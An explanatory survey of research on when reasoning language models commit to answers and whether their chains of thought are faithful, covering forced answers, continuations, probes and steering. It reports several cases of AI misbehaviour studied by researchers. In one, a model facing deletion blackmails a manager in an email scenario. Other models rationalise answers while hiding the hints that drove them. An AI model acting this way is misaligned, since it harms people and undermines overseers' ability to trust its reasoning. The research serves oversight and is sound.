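# Whether language models can change course in mid-reasoning: early commitment, correction and faithfulness

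## What it means for a model to commit, change course and reason faithfully

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards correct outputs), to write out its working at length before it answers. This working is called the chain of thought. It often contains false starts, second thoughts and checks, and it looks much like a person thinking on paper. Researchers want to know how far the resemblance goes: when the answer becomes fixed, whether a model that has gone wrong can recover, whether it could still arrive at other answers in the meantime, and whether the text accurately describes any of this.

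Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026. It comes largely from tests of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on mathematics, logic and multiple-choice questions. Commercial models are harder to study. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of the raw chains of thought. Results from small open models on exam questions may not carry over to the largest systems or to open-ended work.

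### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the question and whatever it has written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. If x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

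p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token after the first depends on the tokens already drawn. The sampler's temperature setting controls how random each draw is. At zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token, and higher values spread the probability over less likely ones. Above zero, the same question gives different chains on different runs. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain is therefore a poor basis for claims about a model, which defines a distribution over possible chains.

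A model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, to produce the probabilities for each next token. The computation at later tokens can use the activations from earlier ones, so the activations may contain information about the answer before the chain of thought reveals it.

The model cannot delete a token once the sampler has drawn it. It can only add more text, such as "Wait, that is wrong", and the mistake stays in the input to every later step. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that a model cannot work out within a single token, such as whether 9,677 is prime. GPT-4 opened with Yes or No about 96% of the time, was usually wrong, and then gave false support for its answer. It wrote that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. In a separate session,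 GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9,677. Across three sets of questions, it rejected 87% of its own false claims when shown them in isolation, so ignorance does not explain most of these errors. The opening answer had influenced the explanation that followed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer cut the error rate sharply, although mistakes in the reasoning could still lead to others.

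Long chains of reasoning would usually fail if models had constant accuracy and never corrected themselves. If each step is right with probability p, then t steps in a row are right with probability pᵗ, which is about 37% for p = 0.99 and t = 100. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument, but its experiments show that accuracy is not constant. Models kept a running sum over many turns, with errors inserted into the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record held, the worse ordinary models did at turn 100, whereas Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed about as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is encouraging, but those models saw only the wrong answers from previous turns, without the reasoning behind them, so the result doesn't show whether a model can recover from an error in the middle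 of a single chain.

Errors compound in long factual answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to lack support if the previous claim had lacked support, with the higher ratios in the larger models. The most direct figures for reasoning chains come from *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, in which Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a nearly complete correct solution as their first step and changed only the number it arrived at. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. More than a quarter of the chains still reached the right answer. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports cases where late errors did more harm than early ones, and later steps often repaired the early errors.

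### Four questions about an unfinished answer

Someone who remarks that a model has "made up its mind" halfway through a chain may have any of these questions in view:

- What would the model answer if it had to stop now?
- Is that answer fixed, or would further reasoning change it?
- Can the model leave the answer without help?
- Can someone else move the model off it?

The probability that a model gives a particular answer when stopped mid-reasoning can easily differ from the probability that it reaches that answer if it continues. In an invented example, a model is working on a multiple-choice question whose right answer is A. Its first two sentences are sound, but the third contains a slip that points to B. An experimenter copies the text up to and including the slip, which is called the prefix, and makes the model answer at once. This forced answer is B with probability 0.9 and A with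 probability 0.1. She then gives the model the same prefix 100 times and lets it reason freely to the end. Of these continuations, 70 end in B and 30 in A.

The model strongly favors B, but it is not committed to B if commitment means that the answer no longer changes as reasoning continues. Nearly a third of the chains continued from this sentence end in a different answer. This makes A a reachable alternative, meaning an answer other than the current one that continuations still produce at a measurable rate. The 0.9 and the 70 in 100 do not conflict, because a forced answer relies on what the model can extract from three sentences, while a continuation lets it do more work, including work that exposes the slip.

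The number of continuations matters too. If 30 of 100 continuations give A, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 40%. If the true rate is 30%, an experimenter who ran only five continuations would have about a one in six chance of seeing no A, and might wrongly report that the model was stuck.

Now suppose that after the ninth sentence the forced answer is B with probability 0.95, and 99 of 100 continuations end in B. By any reasonable standard the model has committed. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) treats a chain as having converged once more than 98% of continuations agree. The forced answer has barely changed since the third sentence, but the outcome distribution, meaning the shares of the possible final answers among the continuations, has moved from 70–30 to 99–1. A researcher who measured only forced answers could have dated the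 commitment six sentences too early. A claim about commitment therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure it is based on.

In 30 chains, the model changed its answer from B to the correct answer, A, without outside help. Such a change within a single chain is called a revision. These revisions alone do not show that the model detects errors. Suppose the experimenter corrects the third sentence so that it points to A, and 30 of 100 continuations then switch to B. The model would be leaving right and wrong answers at the same rate, and its changes from B to A would be due to chance.

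Redirection means changing the model's course from outside, by inserting text or altering its activations. Suppose an experimenter adds "Check the sign in the last line" to the three-sentence prefix, and 45 of 100 continuations end in A. The inserted sentence accounts for about 15 of those, since 30 would have ended in A without it. Commitment describes where the model goes without intervention, not how hard it is to redirect, so a model that never leaves B by itself might still leave it when prompted.

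A real chain of reasoning resembles the invented case. Bogdan and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasoned that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, and pursued the answer 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and the zero that pads it to four digits does not count. The share of continuations that ended correctly fell from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then rose sharply at the thirteenth, when the model began converting the number to decimal. Forced answers at that sentence had zero accuracy, so they did not reveal the change, because the model had chosen a better method but had not yet carried it out.

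### Three senses of "faithful"

Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. This definition doesn't specify exactly what the text must match, and the choice affects results. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave conflicting results on the same data. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes temporal, causal and logical faithfulness.

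Temporal faithfulness concerns whether a model keeps deliberating in its text after its answer is fixed. Parekh and Goyal force an answer after every step and take the first step c at which that answer is correct as the commitment point. In a chain of T steps, the share that comes afterwards is (T − c)/(T − 1), so a ten-step chain with c = 4 scores 6/9, or two thirds. The measure treats the first correct forced answer as final even if later ones differ. It also covers only correct answers, so a model that settled on B in the example above would score zero, as if it had never committed. Nor does it distinguish padding from an honest check that found nothing wrong.

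A chain of thought is causally faithful if its written steps produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from prompt to chain to answer, and unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut from prompt to answer. Reading the chain cannot show which occurred, because even a perfectly consistent chain may be an explanation after the fact, as *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out. Telling them apart requires inserting a step that does not fit the question and checking whether the answer follows the step or the question.

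A right-triangle problem from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the test. The legs are 5 and 12 cm, and a model works out that the hypotenuse is 13 and the perimeter 30. If someone changes the written 13 to 14 and the model then answers 31, it was using that line. If it still answers 30, it may have ignored the line or caught the error, so one must check what it wrote next. A chain that passes may still leave something out. Barez and colleagues also require completeness, meaning the text discloses every critical cause, and Macar and colleagues stress that text can influence an answer without explaining it.

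Reasoning is logically faithful if its steps support the answer. A reader can check this without access to the model, which is convenient, but the check doesn't show whether the model used those steps to reach the answer.

The triangle example shows how a chain can pass one test and fail another. One hypothetical model has memorised the 5-12-13 triangle and would have answered 30 immediately. Its six steps of Pythagoras are logically valid, but they did not produce the answer, and they continue after it was settled. Another model makes an addition error at the end, writes 32 and answers 32. Its logic fails, but the chain accurately records how it reached the answer. A third derives 30 correctly from steps it actually uses, then rechecks the result for four sentences when every continuation would end in 30. Only the temporal test catches that. Barez and colleagues describe a case, modelled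 on errors that other researchers have documented, in which the model writes that the hypotenuse is 16, later uses 13 without comment, and gets the perimeter right. The written steps, followed literally, lead to a different answer, so the 13 must have come from computation that the text does not show.

### Where the question came from and who needs an answer

The modern debate began in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct choice always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models argued for the chosen option in their chains of thought without ever mentioning the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham,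 Chen and colleagues cut the chain off after each sentence, or planted a mistake and let the model continue, and counted how often the final answer changed. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. On seven of eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter one did, which suggested that more capable models rely less on the text. Those chains averaged four sentences and came from chat models prompted to think step by step. The chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied two years later averaged 144 sentences, so the old percentages are no guide to current models, though researchers still use the methods.

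Palod and colleagues tested whether reading a model's chain of reasoning helps people judge its answer. They showed high-school graduates, 25 to a group, exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. Readers who saw the full chain accepted 75.0% of the right answers, against 60.4% for readers who saw the answer alone. For wrong answers the figures were 54.0% and 54.2%. Acceptance therefore rose only for right answers, although the paper's abstract claims that such chains raise it whether or not the answer is correct. Still, the chain seems not to have helped readers catch errors. When readers called a chain helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged correctly only 56% of the time; when they found it unhelpful, they judged correctly 67% of the time. The groups were small, so differences of a few points mean little.

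Researchers also rely on chains of thought. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on the subject from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and 217 of them based a method or a safety claim on treating the chain as an account of the model's reasoning.

The stakes are higher for people who oversee models. Anthropic explained in April 2025 that safety researchers search chains of thought for things a model leaves out of its final output, which can help them spot deception. The same post reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually failed to mention hints it had used. An overseer who wants to know why a model acted needs its reasoning to be causally faithful, not just logically sound. One who wants to intervene also needs to know when the model committed to its answer. If the outcome is still open when a worrying sentence appears, a correction inserted there may only have to shift the model slightly.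 If the model committed twenty sentences earlier, the overseer can still block the output, but a correction has to overturn an answer the model would not have abandoned on its own.

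## How to read a model's answer before it has finished reasoning

To find when a model commits to an answer, a researcher has to find out what it would answer before it has finished reasoning. She can make it answer immediately, let it continue many times and count how often it reaches each answer, look for the answer in its activations, or ask a second model to read the text so far. These methods measure different things, and the estimates from two of them can differ by more than a thousand tokens on the same chain of reasoning.

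### Forced answers

To force an answer, an experimenter cuts the chain after sentence i, adds the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and appends an answer stub such as "Therefore, the final answer is" for the model to complete. With x for the question, cᵢ for the prefix and s for the stub, she then reads off

P(a | x, cᵢ, s)

for each possible answer a. On multiple-choice questions this takes a single run. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, took the raw scores z that the model gave the four letters and converted them into probabilities:

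P(A) = exp(z_A) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)]

When the answer is open-ended, the model has to write it out. Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 forced answers at every sentence to get a distribution of answers. Repeating the procedure along the chain gives a series of answers, A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, which *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) calls an answer trajectory. A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. If it is already the final answer, the chain may have contributed nothing. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) dropped every chain whose A₀ was correct, so its results cover only problems on which reasoning helped.

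The method takes little compute. A chain of 200 sentences needs 201 runs of a few tokens each, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a 50- to 70-fold saving over free reasoning.

Its main weakness is that the stub pushes the model to decide. The four probabilities above add up to 1 even if the model, left alone, would have gone on to check its work. The results also depend on the stub's wording. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) tried five stubs on the same 100 mathematics problems, a tenth of the way into chains from Qwen3-32B, and the share of correct answers ranged from 5% to 41%. Another problem is that different answers can begin with the same token. Scalena and colleagues read the model's confidence from the first token of its answer, so they had to discard chains in which this happened.

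A forced answer may also simply copy a number from the text. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models finished chains with sound reasoning but a wrong answer on the last line. Accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero in models of about 7 billion parameters, whereas Qwen2.5-32B adopted the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. A small model that has just written "so maybe 20" may therefore answer 20 without having settled on it.

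### Free continuations

The alternative is to let the model finish. If k of N continuations end in a given answer, the estimated rate is p = k/N, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

For N = 16 and p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.125, so a result of 8 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 75%. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations. Even if all 16 agree, other answers could still have a true rate of up to 17%.

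Sixteen continuations from each of 200 sentences make 3,200 runs. Since they start at every point in the chain, they average about half a chain in length, so studying one chain means generating about as much text as 1,600 full chains. Macar and colleagues, who usually ran 100 continuations per sentence, consider the compute required the main limitation and think the method is better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. In an experiment on résumé screening, they used less compute by generating 500 chains for each version of a résumé, running one continuation from each sentence, and pooling similar sentences into clusters. This gives the average effect of a kind of sentence, but not the effect of one sentence in one chain.

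Length limits can distort counts of how often a model commits to an answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) first allowed 1,024 tokens per run, and thinking appeared to make a model less likely to commit to a wrong answer. But of the 35 thinking runs without a commitment, 31 had hit the limit before they finished. With 4,096 tokens, no run hit the limit, and the apparent benefit disappeared.

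Interpreting agreement between continuations is a harder problem. Suppose a competent model has to multiply 347 by 268, and an experimenter stops it after its first word. Nearly all continuations from that point will end in 92,996 because the model will do the multiplication each time, even if it had done none of it when it was stopped.

### Probes

A probe looks for the answer in the activations. At each token, every layer of the model (a stage of its computation) produces a list of several thousand numbers, h. The simplest probes draw on one token. For yes/no questions, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) averages the activations at the last token before the reasoning, separately for the questions that the model went on to answer yes and no, and subtracts one average from the other:

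w = μ_yes − μ_no

A new question's score is the cosine of the angle between w and the question's h. Performance is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question, so guessing would give 0.5.

In a long chain the useful information may sit at a few scattered tokens. An attention probe learns which ones to weight. In its simplest form, with q and W learned in training, it computes

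αₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

P(answer) = softmax(W Σₜ αₜhₜ)

where the sums run over all tokens so far and softmax is the conversion into probabilities used above for the four letters. Boppana and colleagues trained such probes on prefixes of random length to predict the answer that the model would eventually give. Single-token linear probes performed near chance on this task, while attention probes succeeded, so the failure of one probe does not show that the information is missing.

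Probes require access to the model's activations and a training set of finished reasoning chains. Once trained, they add almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

A probe is itself a small trained system, however, and it can be right for the wrong reasons. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a decoder may have learned to reconstruct a property that the model never worked out. Several controls address this:

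- A classifier that sees only the words of the prompt shows how much the question gives away. In *Why2Speak* (2026), activation probes beat such a classifier only modestly before the reasoning and by a wide margin after it.
- A probe trained on scrambled labels shows what the probe can achieve without the property of interest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels among states at the same position in the chain, which exposes a probe that has learned only where in the chain a state comes from.
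- Questions that the model gets wrong separate its answer from the right one. A probe that solves the problem by itself should do badly on them.

*Why2Speak* also chooses the layer using training data alone, since picking the best of many layers on the test questions inflates the score.

None of this rules out a confusion that Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, identified. A chain that weighs several candidates names them, and just before a name appears the activations must contain what the model needs to write it. A probe may be picking up the next name instead of the eventual choice. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidates and took the token just before it first named a wrong one, provided that the right one had not yet appeared. They trained two probes there, one for the next name and one for the final answer, and compared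 their margins over chance:

gap = [accuracy(next name) − chance] − [accuracy(final answer) − chance]

The probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% by chance. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% by chance, so its margin over chance was about 70 points smaller. The final-answer probe was sensitive enough to detect an artificial answer signal planted in the activations at a tenth of full strength. In the conclusions of the chains, its accuracy rose from 18% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared to 86% one token before.

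This finding is a serious warning for anyone who uses probes to work out when a model made a decision, but it does not hold everywhere. When Han and colleagues applied an attention-based probe to Qwen3-8B with thinking switched on, using 467 general-knowledge questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next name. The model, task, positions and probe all changed between the two experiments, so the researchers could not tell which change reversed the result.

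### A second model as reader

The last method uses only the text. Boppana and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the question and a prefix of another model's reasoning, and asked which of four answers that model had committed to. Gemini could reply "N/A" if the prefix did not show a committed answer, which discouraged it from working out the question itself. The method takes one call per prefix and works for any model whose reasoning is visible.

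A monitor of this kind detects only what a reader could learn from the written reasoning, so it will miss an answer that the model has settled on but not written. It may also solve the problem itself, despite its instructions. Running it on the question without the reasoning shows how often that happens. Its accuracy is hard to compare with that of the other methods, because a forced choice among four letters is right a quarter of the time by chance, while an "N/A" scores zero if it counts as an error.

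### Edited chains and resampled ones

Researchers also test what a chain of reasoning does by planting an error, deleting a step or inserting a doubt, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023. Such edits can measure something unintended. When Garcia corrupted the last third of worked solutions to school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell by 76 points. When Garcia first removed the line stating the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so most of the apparent importance of the late steps had come from that line.

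A handwritten sentence may also be one the model would never produce at that point. Macar and colleagues tested whether this matters, using a scenario from Anthropic in which a model runs a company's email. The model learns that a manager plans to wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair, and it sometimes blackmails him. They took reasoning chains that led to blackmail and inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or an alternative plan. Some of these sentences were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model in another context. For comparison, they sampled many next sentences from the model at the same position and kept those with the intended meaning.

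The borrowed and handwritten sentences had average effects near zero, whereas the resampled ones shifted behavior much more, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The model ignored 24.5% of handwritten insertions and 11.4% of resampled ones. Identical text gives identical probabilities for what follows, whoever wrote it, so the difference must come from which sentences were inserted, and the resampled ones fit the context. The advantage did not carry over clearly to mathematics, where the model ignored 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of resampled ones. Resampling also cannot test a sentence that the model never writes at that point, which limits its use for correcting the model from outside.

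When researchers delete a sentence, the model may write the same thing again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until nothing similar reappeared, and called the number of rounds this took the sentence's resilience. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how the chains ended. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect, though someone reading only the chains might well have blamed the statements about self-preservation.

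Researchers also used continuations to trace the influence of a hint. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a note saying that a professor favored a particular wrong option. They took 40 chains of thought that ended in this option without mentioning the note, copied longer and longer prefixes of each into a prompt without the note, and sampled 100 continuations from each prefix. The share of continuations ending in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible, a pattern that forcing one answer at the end of the chain would not have shown.

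*Thought Anchors*, the earlier study by Bogdan and colleagues, asked which sentences matter most in mathematics. It scores a sentence by comparing the distribution of final answers without it, P, to the distribution with it, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) log[P(a)/Q(a)]

A sentence that moves the outcome from 70–30 to 99–1 scores about 0.78 with natural logarithms, and a sentence that changes nothing scores zero. For P, the researchers counted only continuations in which the replacement sentence differed in meaning from the original.

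Calculations ranked highest when measured by forced answers, but continuations gave the top ranks to sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that turned back from an earlier step. A calculation changes what the model can state immediately, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable. This is why forced answers missed the turning point in the base-16 problem described earlier. To check the results, the team blocked later tokens from drawing on a given sentence and measured how the later text changed. This measure correlated positively with resampling in 19 of 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20. All 20 chains came from one model and ten problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, so the ranking may not hold for easier or harder problems.

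### When forced answers and continuations disagree

Wang and Zhu compared the two methods on a larger scale. They tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with thinking on and off, and GPT-OSS-120B. All the models were given 500 competition-style mathematics problems (MATH-500) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), and the Qwen models also did 164 programming tasks. Wang and Zhu cut each chain at every tenth of its length, and at each cut they forced one answer and sampled eight continuations. They called an answer recoverable from the first cut at which at least 75% of continuations were correct, or 87.5% for Qwen with thinking off. By this measure, the models wrote 52% to 88% of their tokens after the answer was recoverable, with the highest shares in programming.

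Eight is a small sample. Wang and Zhu use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound, to argue that the measured rate will be within 0.25 of the true one at least 91% of the time. The bound guarantees only 1 − 2exp(−2 × 8 × 0.25²), or 26%. An exact calculation for a true rate of one half gives 93%, so the estimates are more reliable than the bound implies, but the 91% guarantee doesn't hold.

A tenth of the way into the chain, the methods gave very different success rates (in percent):

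| Model | MATH-500, continuations | MATH-500, forced | GPQA-Diamond, continuations | GPQA-Diamond, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 75 | 34 | 73 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 76 | 29 | 65 | 40 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 70 | 25 | 64 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 74 | 21 | 60 | 34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 22 | 82 | 19 |

The abstract says forced answers failed in 42% of the recoverable cases, but this seems to be a slip. The paper reports 208 failures for Qwen3-32B with thinking on, which is 42% of all 500 mathematics problems. About 70% of the problems were recoverable at that point, so forcing an answer failed on roughly 59% of the recoverable ones. This is consistent with the paper's statement that forcing failed on the majority of them.

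Some wrong forced answers look like the result of interrupted arithmetic. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100 equals −50, and all eight continuations reached that answer, but the forced answer was 50. In another problem, the model had to apply f(x) = 2ˣ four times, starting from 1, and then take the square root. The right answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, which is a value from partway through the calculation.

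Wang and Zhu blame the stub for pulling the model away from the text it would naturally write. They prove that the gap cannot exceed the total variation distance between the free and forced distributions, meaning the largest difference in probability that the two give to any set of answers. With a* for the correct answer:

P_free(a*) − P_forced(a*) ≤ d(P_free, P_forced)

This follows from the definition and would be true whatever caused the gap, so the experiments are more informative. The gap was at least 39 points with each of the five stubs, and for Qwen3-32B with thinking on, it shrank from 54 points at 10% of the chain to about 5 at 70%. However, the paper's formula attaches the stub to the unfinished reasoning without closing it first, as Scalena and colleagues do, and the five stubs differ only in wording. Closing the reasoning might have removed part of the gap.

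The paper's subtitle is "Models Know the Answer Before They Can Say It", but its control experiments suggest a simpler explanation, that the outcome was predictable because the model could work out the answer, as with 347 × 268. On mathematics problems within its ability, Qwen3-32B with thinking on succeeded 87.6% of the time by majority vote with no prefix, against 89.0% for continuations from the 10% point. Those continuations averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 that remained in the original chains, so the model did nearly all of its reasoning after the cut. Replacing 30% of the prefix with random tokens lowered success only from 97.5% to 94.8% on 50 problems. Wang and Zhu read this as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but the result would be the same if the model didn't need the prefix.

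Longer prefixes raised scores on harder questions. GPT-OSS-120B scored 78.3% on the science questions without a prefix, 81.7% with the first 10% of the reasoning chain and 87.1% with the first half. That rise is better evidence of progress towards an answer than a high score at the start.

The disagreement undermines any unqualified claim that a model had decided by a certain point. On 50 mathematics problems examined more closely, continuations from the first 2% of the chain were right about 90% of the time, while forced answers took until the halfway mark to reach 91%. To establish a commitment, a researcher must show not only high agreement among continuations but also that the prefix changed the outcome compared with no prefix, and that later text did not change it again. Recovering the answer at one point does not show that later text left it unchanged. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on,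 success on mathematics fell from 81.0% at the middle of the chain to 67.5% at the nine-tenths mark. Wang and Zhu suggest that later text disturbs the answer, but they also mention capping continuations at twice the remaining length. If that cap applied here, some runs near the end may have been cut off before they reached an answer.

Forced answers are sometimes nearly as accurate as those reached through free reasoning. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a forecasting model's forced answer matched the answer it gave most often when reasoning freely on 67% of test questions, and free reasoning was only 1.9 points more accurate. Forecasts may require less calculation than mathematics problems.

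Wang and Zhu also used their measure to save time by stopping the chain once enough continuations agreed and returning the majority answer. This shortened the main chain by 70% to 78% and raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points, but used three to five times as many tokens in total. They attribute the gain mostly to stopping models before they overwrite a correct answer, rather than to voting alone. Their comparison with voting is doubtful, because voting normally improves accuracy, yet in their tests a majority vote over eight full chains solved 71.8% of the mathematics problems, compared with 82% for a single chain.

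### A protocol for measuring commitment

No single method is enough, but forced answers are cheap enough to use everywhere and continuations can check them where it counts. For a chain of about 200 sentences, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. Define commitment before looking at the data, for example as the first sentence from which at least 98% of continuations agree at every later check. Include wrong answers as well as right ones.
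2. Measure the starting point. Force an answer with no reasoning, and let the model solve the question from scratch at least 16 times.
3. Force an answer after every sentence, with the reasoning properly closed and at least two different stubs. Note where the prefix already states a candidate answer.
4. Sample 16 continuations at each tenth of the chain, then 100 at the few sentences around which the outcome shifts. With nine cuts and three such sentences this takes 444 runs instead of 3,200. If all 100 agree, the true rate of other answers is probably below 3%.
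5. Give every run enough tokens to finish, and count those that do not separately from those that reach no answer.
6. If the activations are available, train a probe on other questions and choose its layer there. Compare it with a text-only classifier, a probe trained on shuffled labels and a probe for the next candidate that the model will name.
7. If a text monitor is part of the study, let it abstain, and test it on the question alone.
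8. When testing the effect of a sentence, compare handwritten versions with ones sampled from the model, and include a neutral sentence to show what any interruption does.

A published result should give the model, temperature, token limit, exact stubs, number of continuations and margins of error, and say which chains the researchers excluded and why. It should also report when the model committed to an answer, separately for each method. An invented example is: "The forced answer was stable from sentence 88 with both stubs. From sentence 61 onward, at least 98 of 100 continuations agreed at each sentence checked, compared with 9 of 16 runs without a prefix."

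## Answers settled before the reasoning begins

The earliest place to look for a model's answer is the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. If the final answer can already be predicted from the activations there, the reasoning that follows may only be justifying it. That depends on whether the early answer causes the final one or merely agrees with it.

### Reading the answer at the end of the prompt

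Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) investigated both questions in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*. They tested Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. All five are instruction-tuned models, which can reason step by step when asked but have no special training to do so at length. The models answered four sets of yes/no questions. In Anachronisms, they judged whether a sentence put something in the wrong era, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima. In Sports Understanding, they judged whether a statement about an athlete was plausible, in Social Chemistry whether an action was acceptable, and in Logical Deduction whether a claim followed from clues about the order of some objects. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers read the models' activations at the colon.

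They used the difference-of-averages probe described in the previous section, trained on 500 questions per task and tested on 500 others. The probe's AUC (area under the curve) would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of "yes" from "no" questions. The AUC exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were all five models on Logical Deduction and the smallest Qwen on Sports Understanding.

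The table gives the range across the five models. Its last two columns show how often a correct answer changed when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a version that GPT-5 had edited to imply the opposite answer without stating it.

| Task | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning falsified |
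|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | −10 to +12 | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social Chemistry | −1 to +3 | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports Understanding | +7 to +11 | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical Deduction | 0 to +24 | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Answers were hardest to predict on Logical Deduction, where reasoning helped most, which suggests that the models worked those answers out as they wrote. Reasoning didn't improve the smallest Gemma's accuracy on that task, yet its answers were still hard to predict, so its reasoning may have changed answers without making them better. The AUCs are slightly inflated because they come from whichever layer did best on the test questions. Some answers are also easy to guess from the question alone, such as whether a model will approve of "keeping things clean".

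The most informative row is Anachronisms, where the probe was almost perfect but falsified reasoning overturned more than half of the correct answers in every model. An answer can therefore be highly predictable before the reasoning and still be changed by it. Cox and colleagues accept this, and describe the early answer as one that the model holds "defeasibly".

### Steering towards the other answer

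To test for causation, the researchers added the probe's direction, w, to the model's activations, h, at every token after the prompt:

h′ = h + αw

They took questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer, with a strength α of up to 20 in either direction. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w.

Steering along the probe direction flipped more than half of the answers, and it flipped more than random pushes did for every model and task. This comparison matters more than the 50% figure because strong random pushes also flipped up to about half of the answers. A model too disrupted to reason guesses between the two options and is wrong half the time. The gap was widest for the largest Gemma and Qwen models, which random pushes disturbed less. Very strong steering often produced text with no recognizable answer, and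 the researchers excluded those runs.

The models fitted their written reasoning to the planted answer in two main ways. Sometimes a model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow, which Cox and colleagues call non-entailment. For example, one model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, repeated this, and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. In other cases the model invented a premise, which they call confabulation. One steered model was told that Mel finished above Ada in a golf tournament, but wrote that Ada had finished above Mel and concluded that Ada came first.

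In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, GPT-5-mini most often found both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow, with 108 cases. It labeled 47 others as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and five as sound, though a wrong answer should never have sound reasoning. On a second pass, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Much of the steered reasoning was therefore bad, but the confabulated chains are harder to dismiss as general breakdown because their false premises supported the conclusion.

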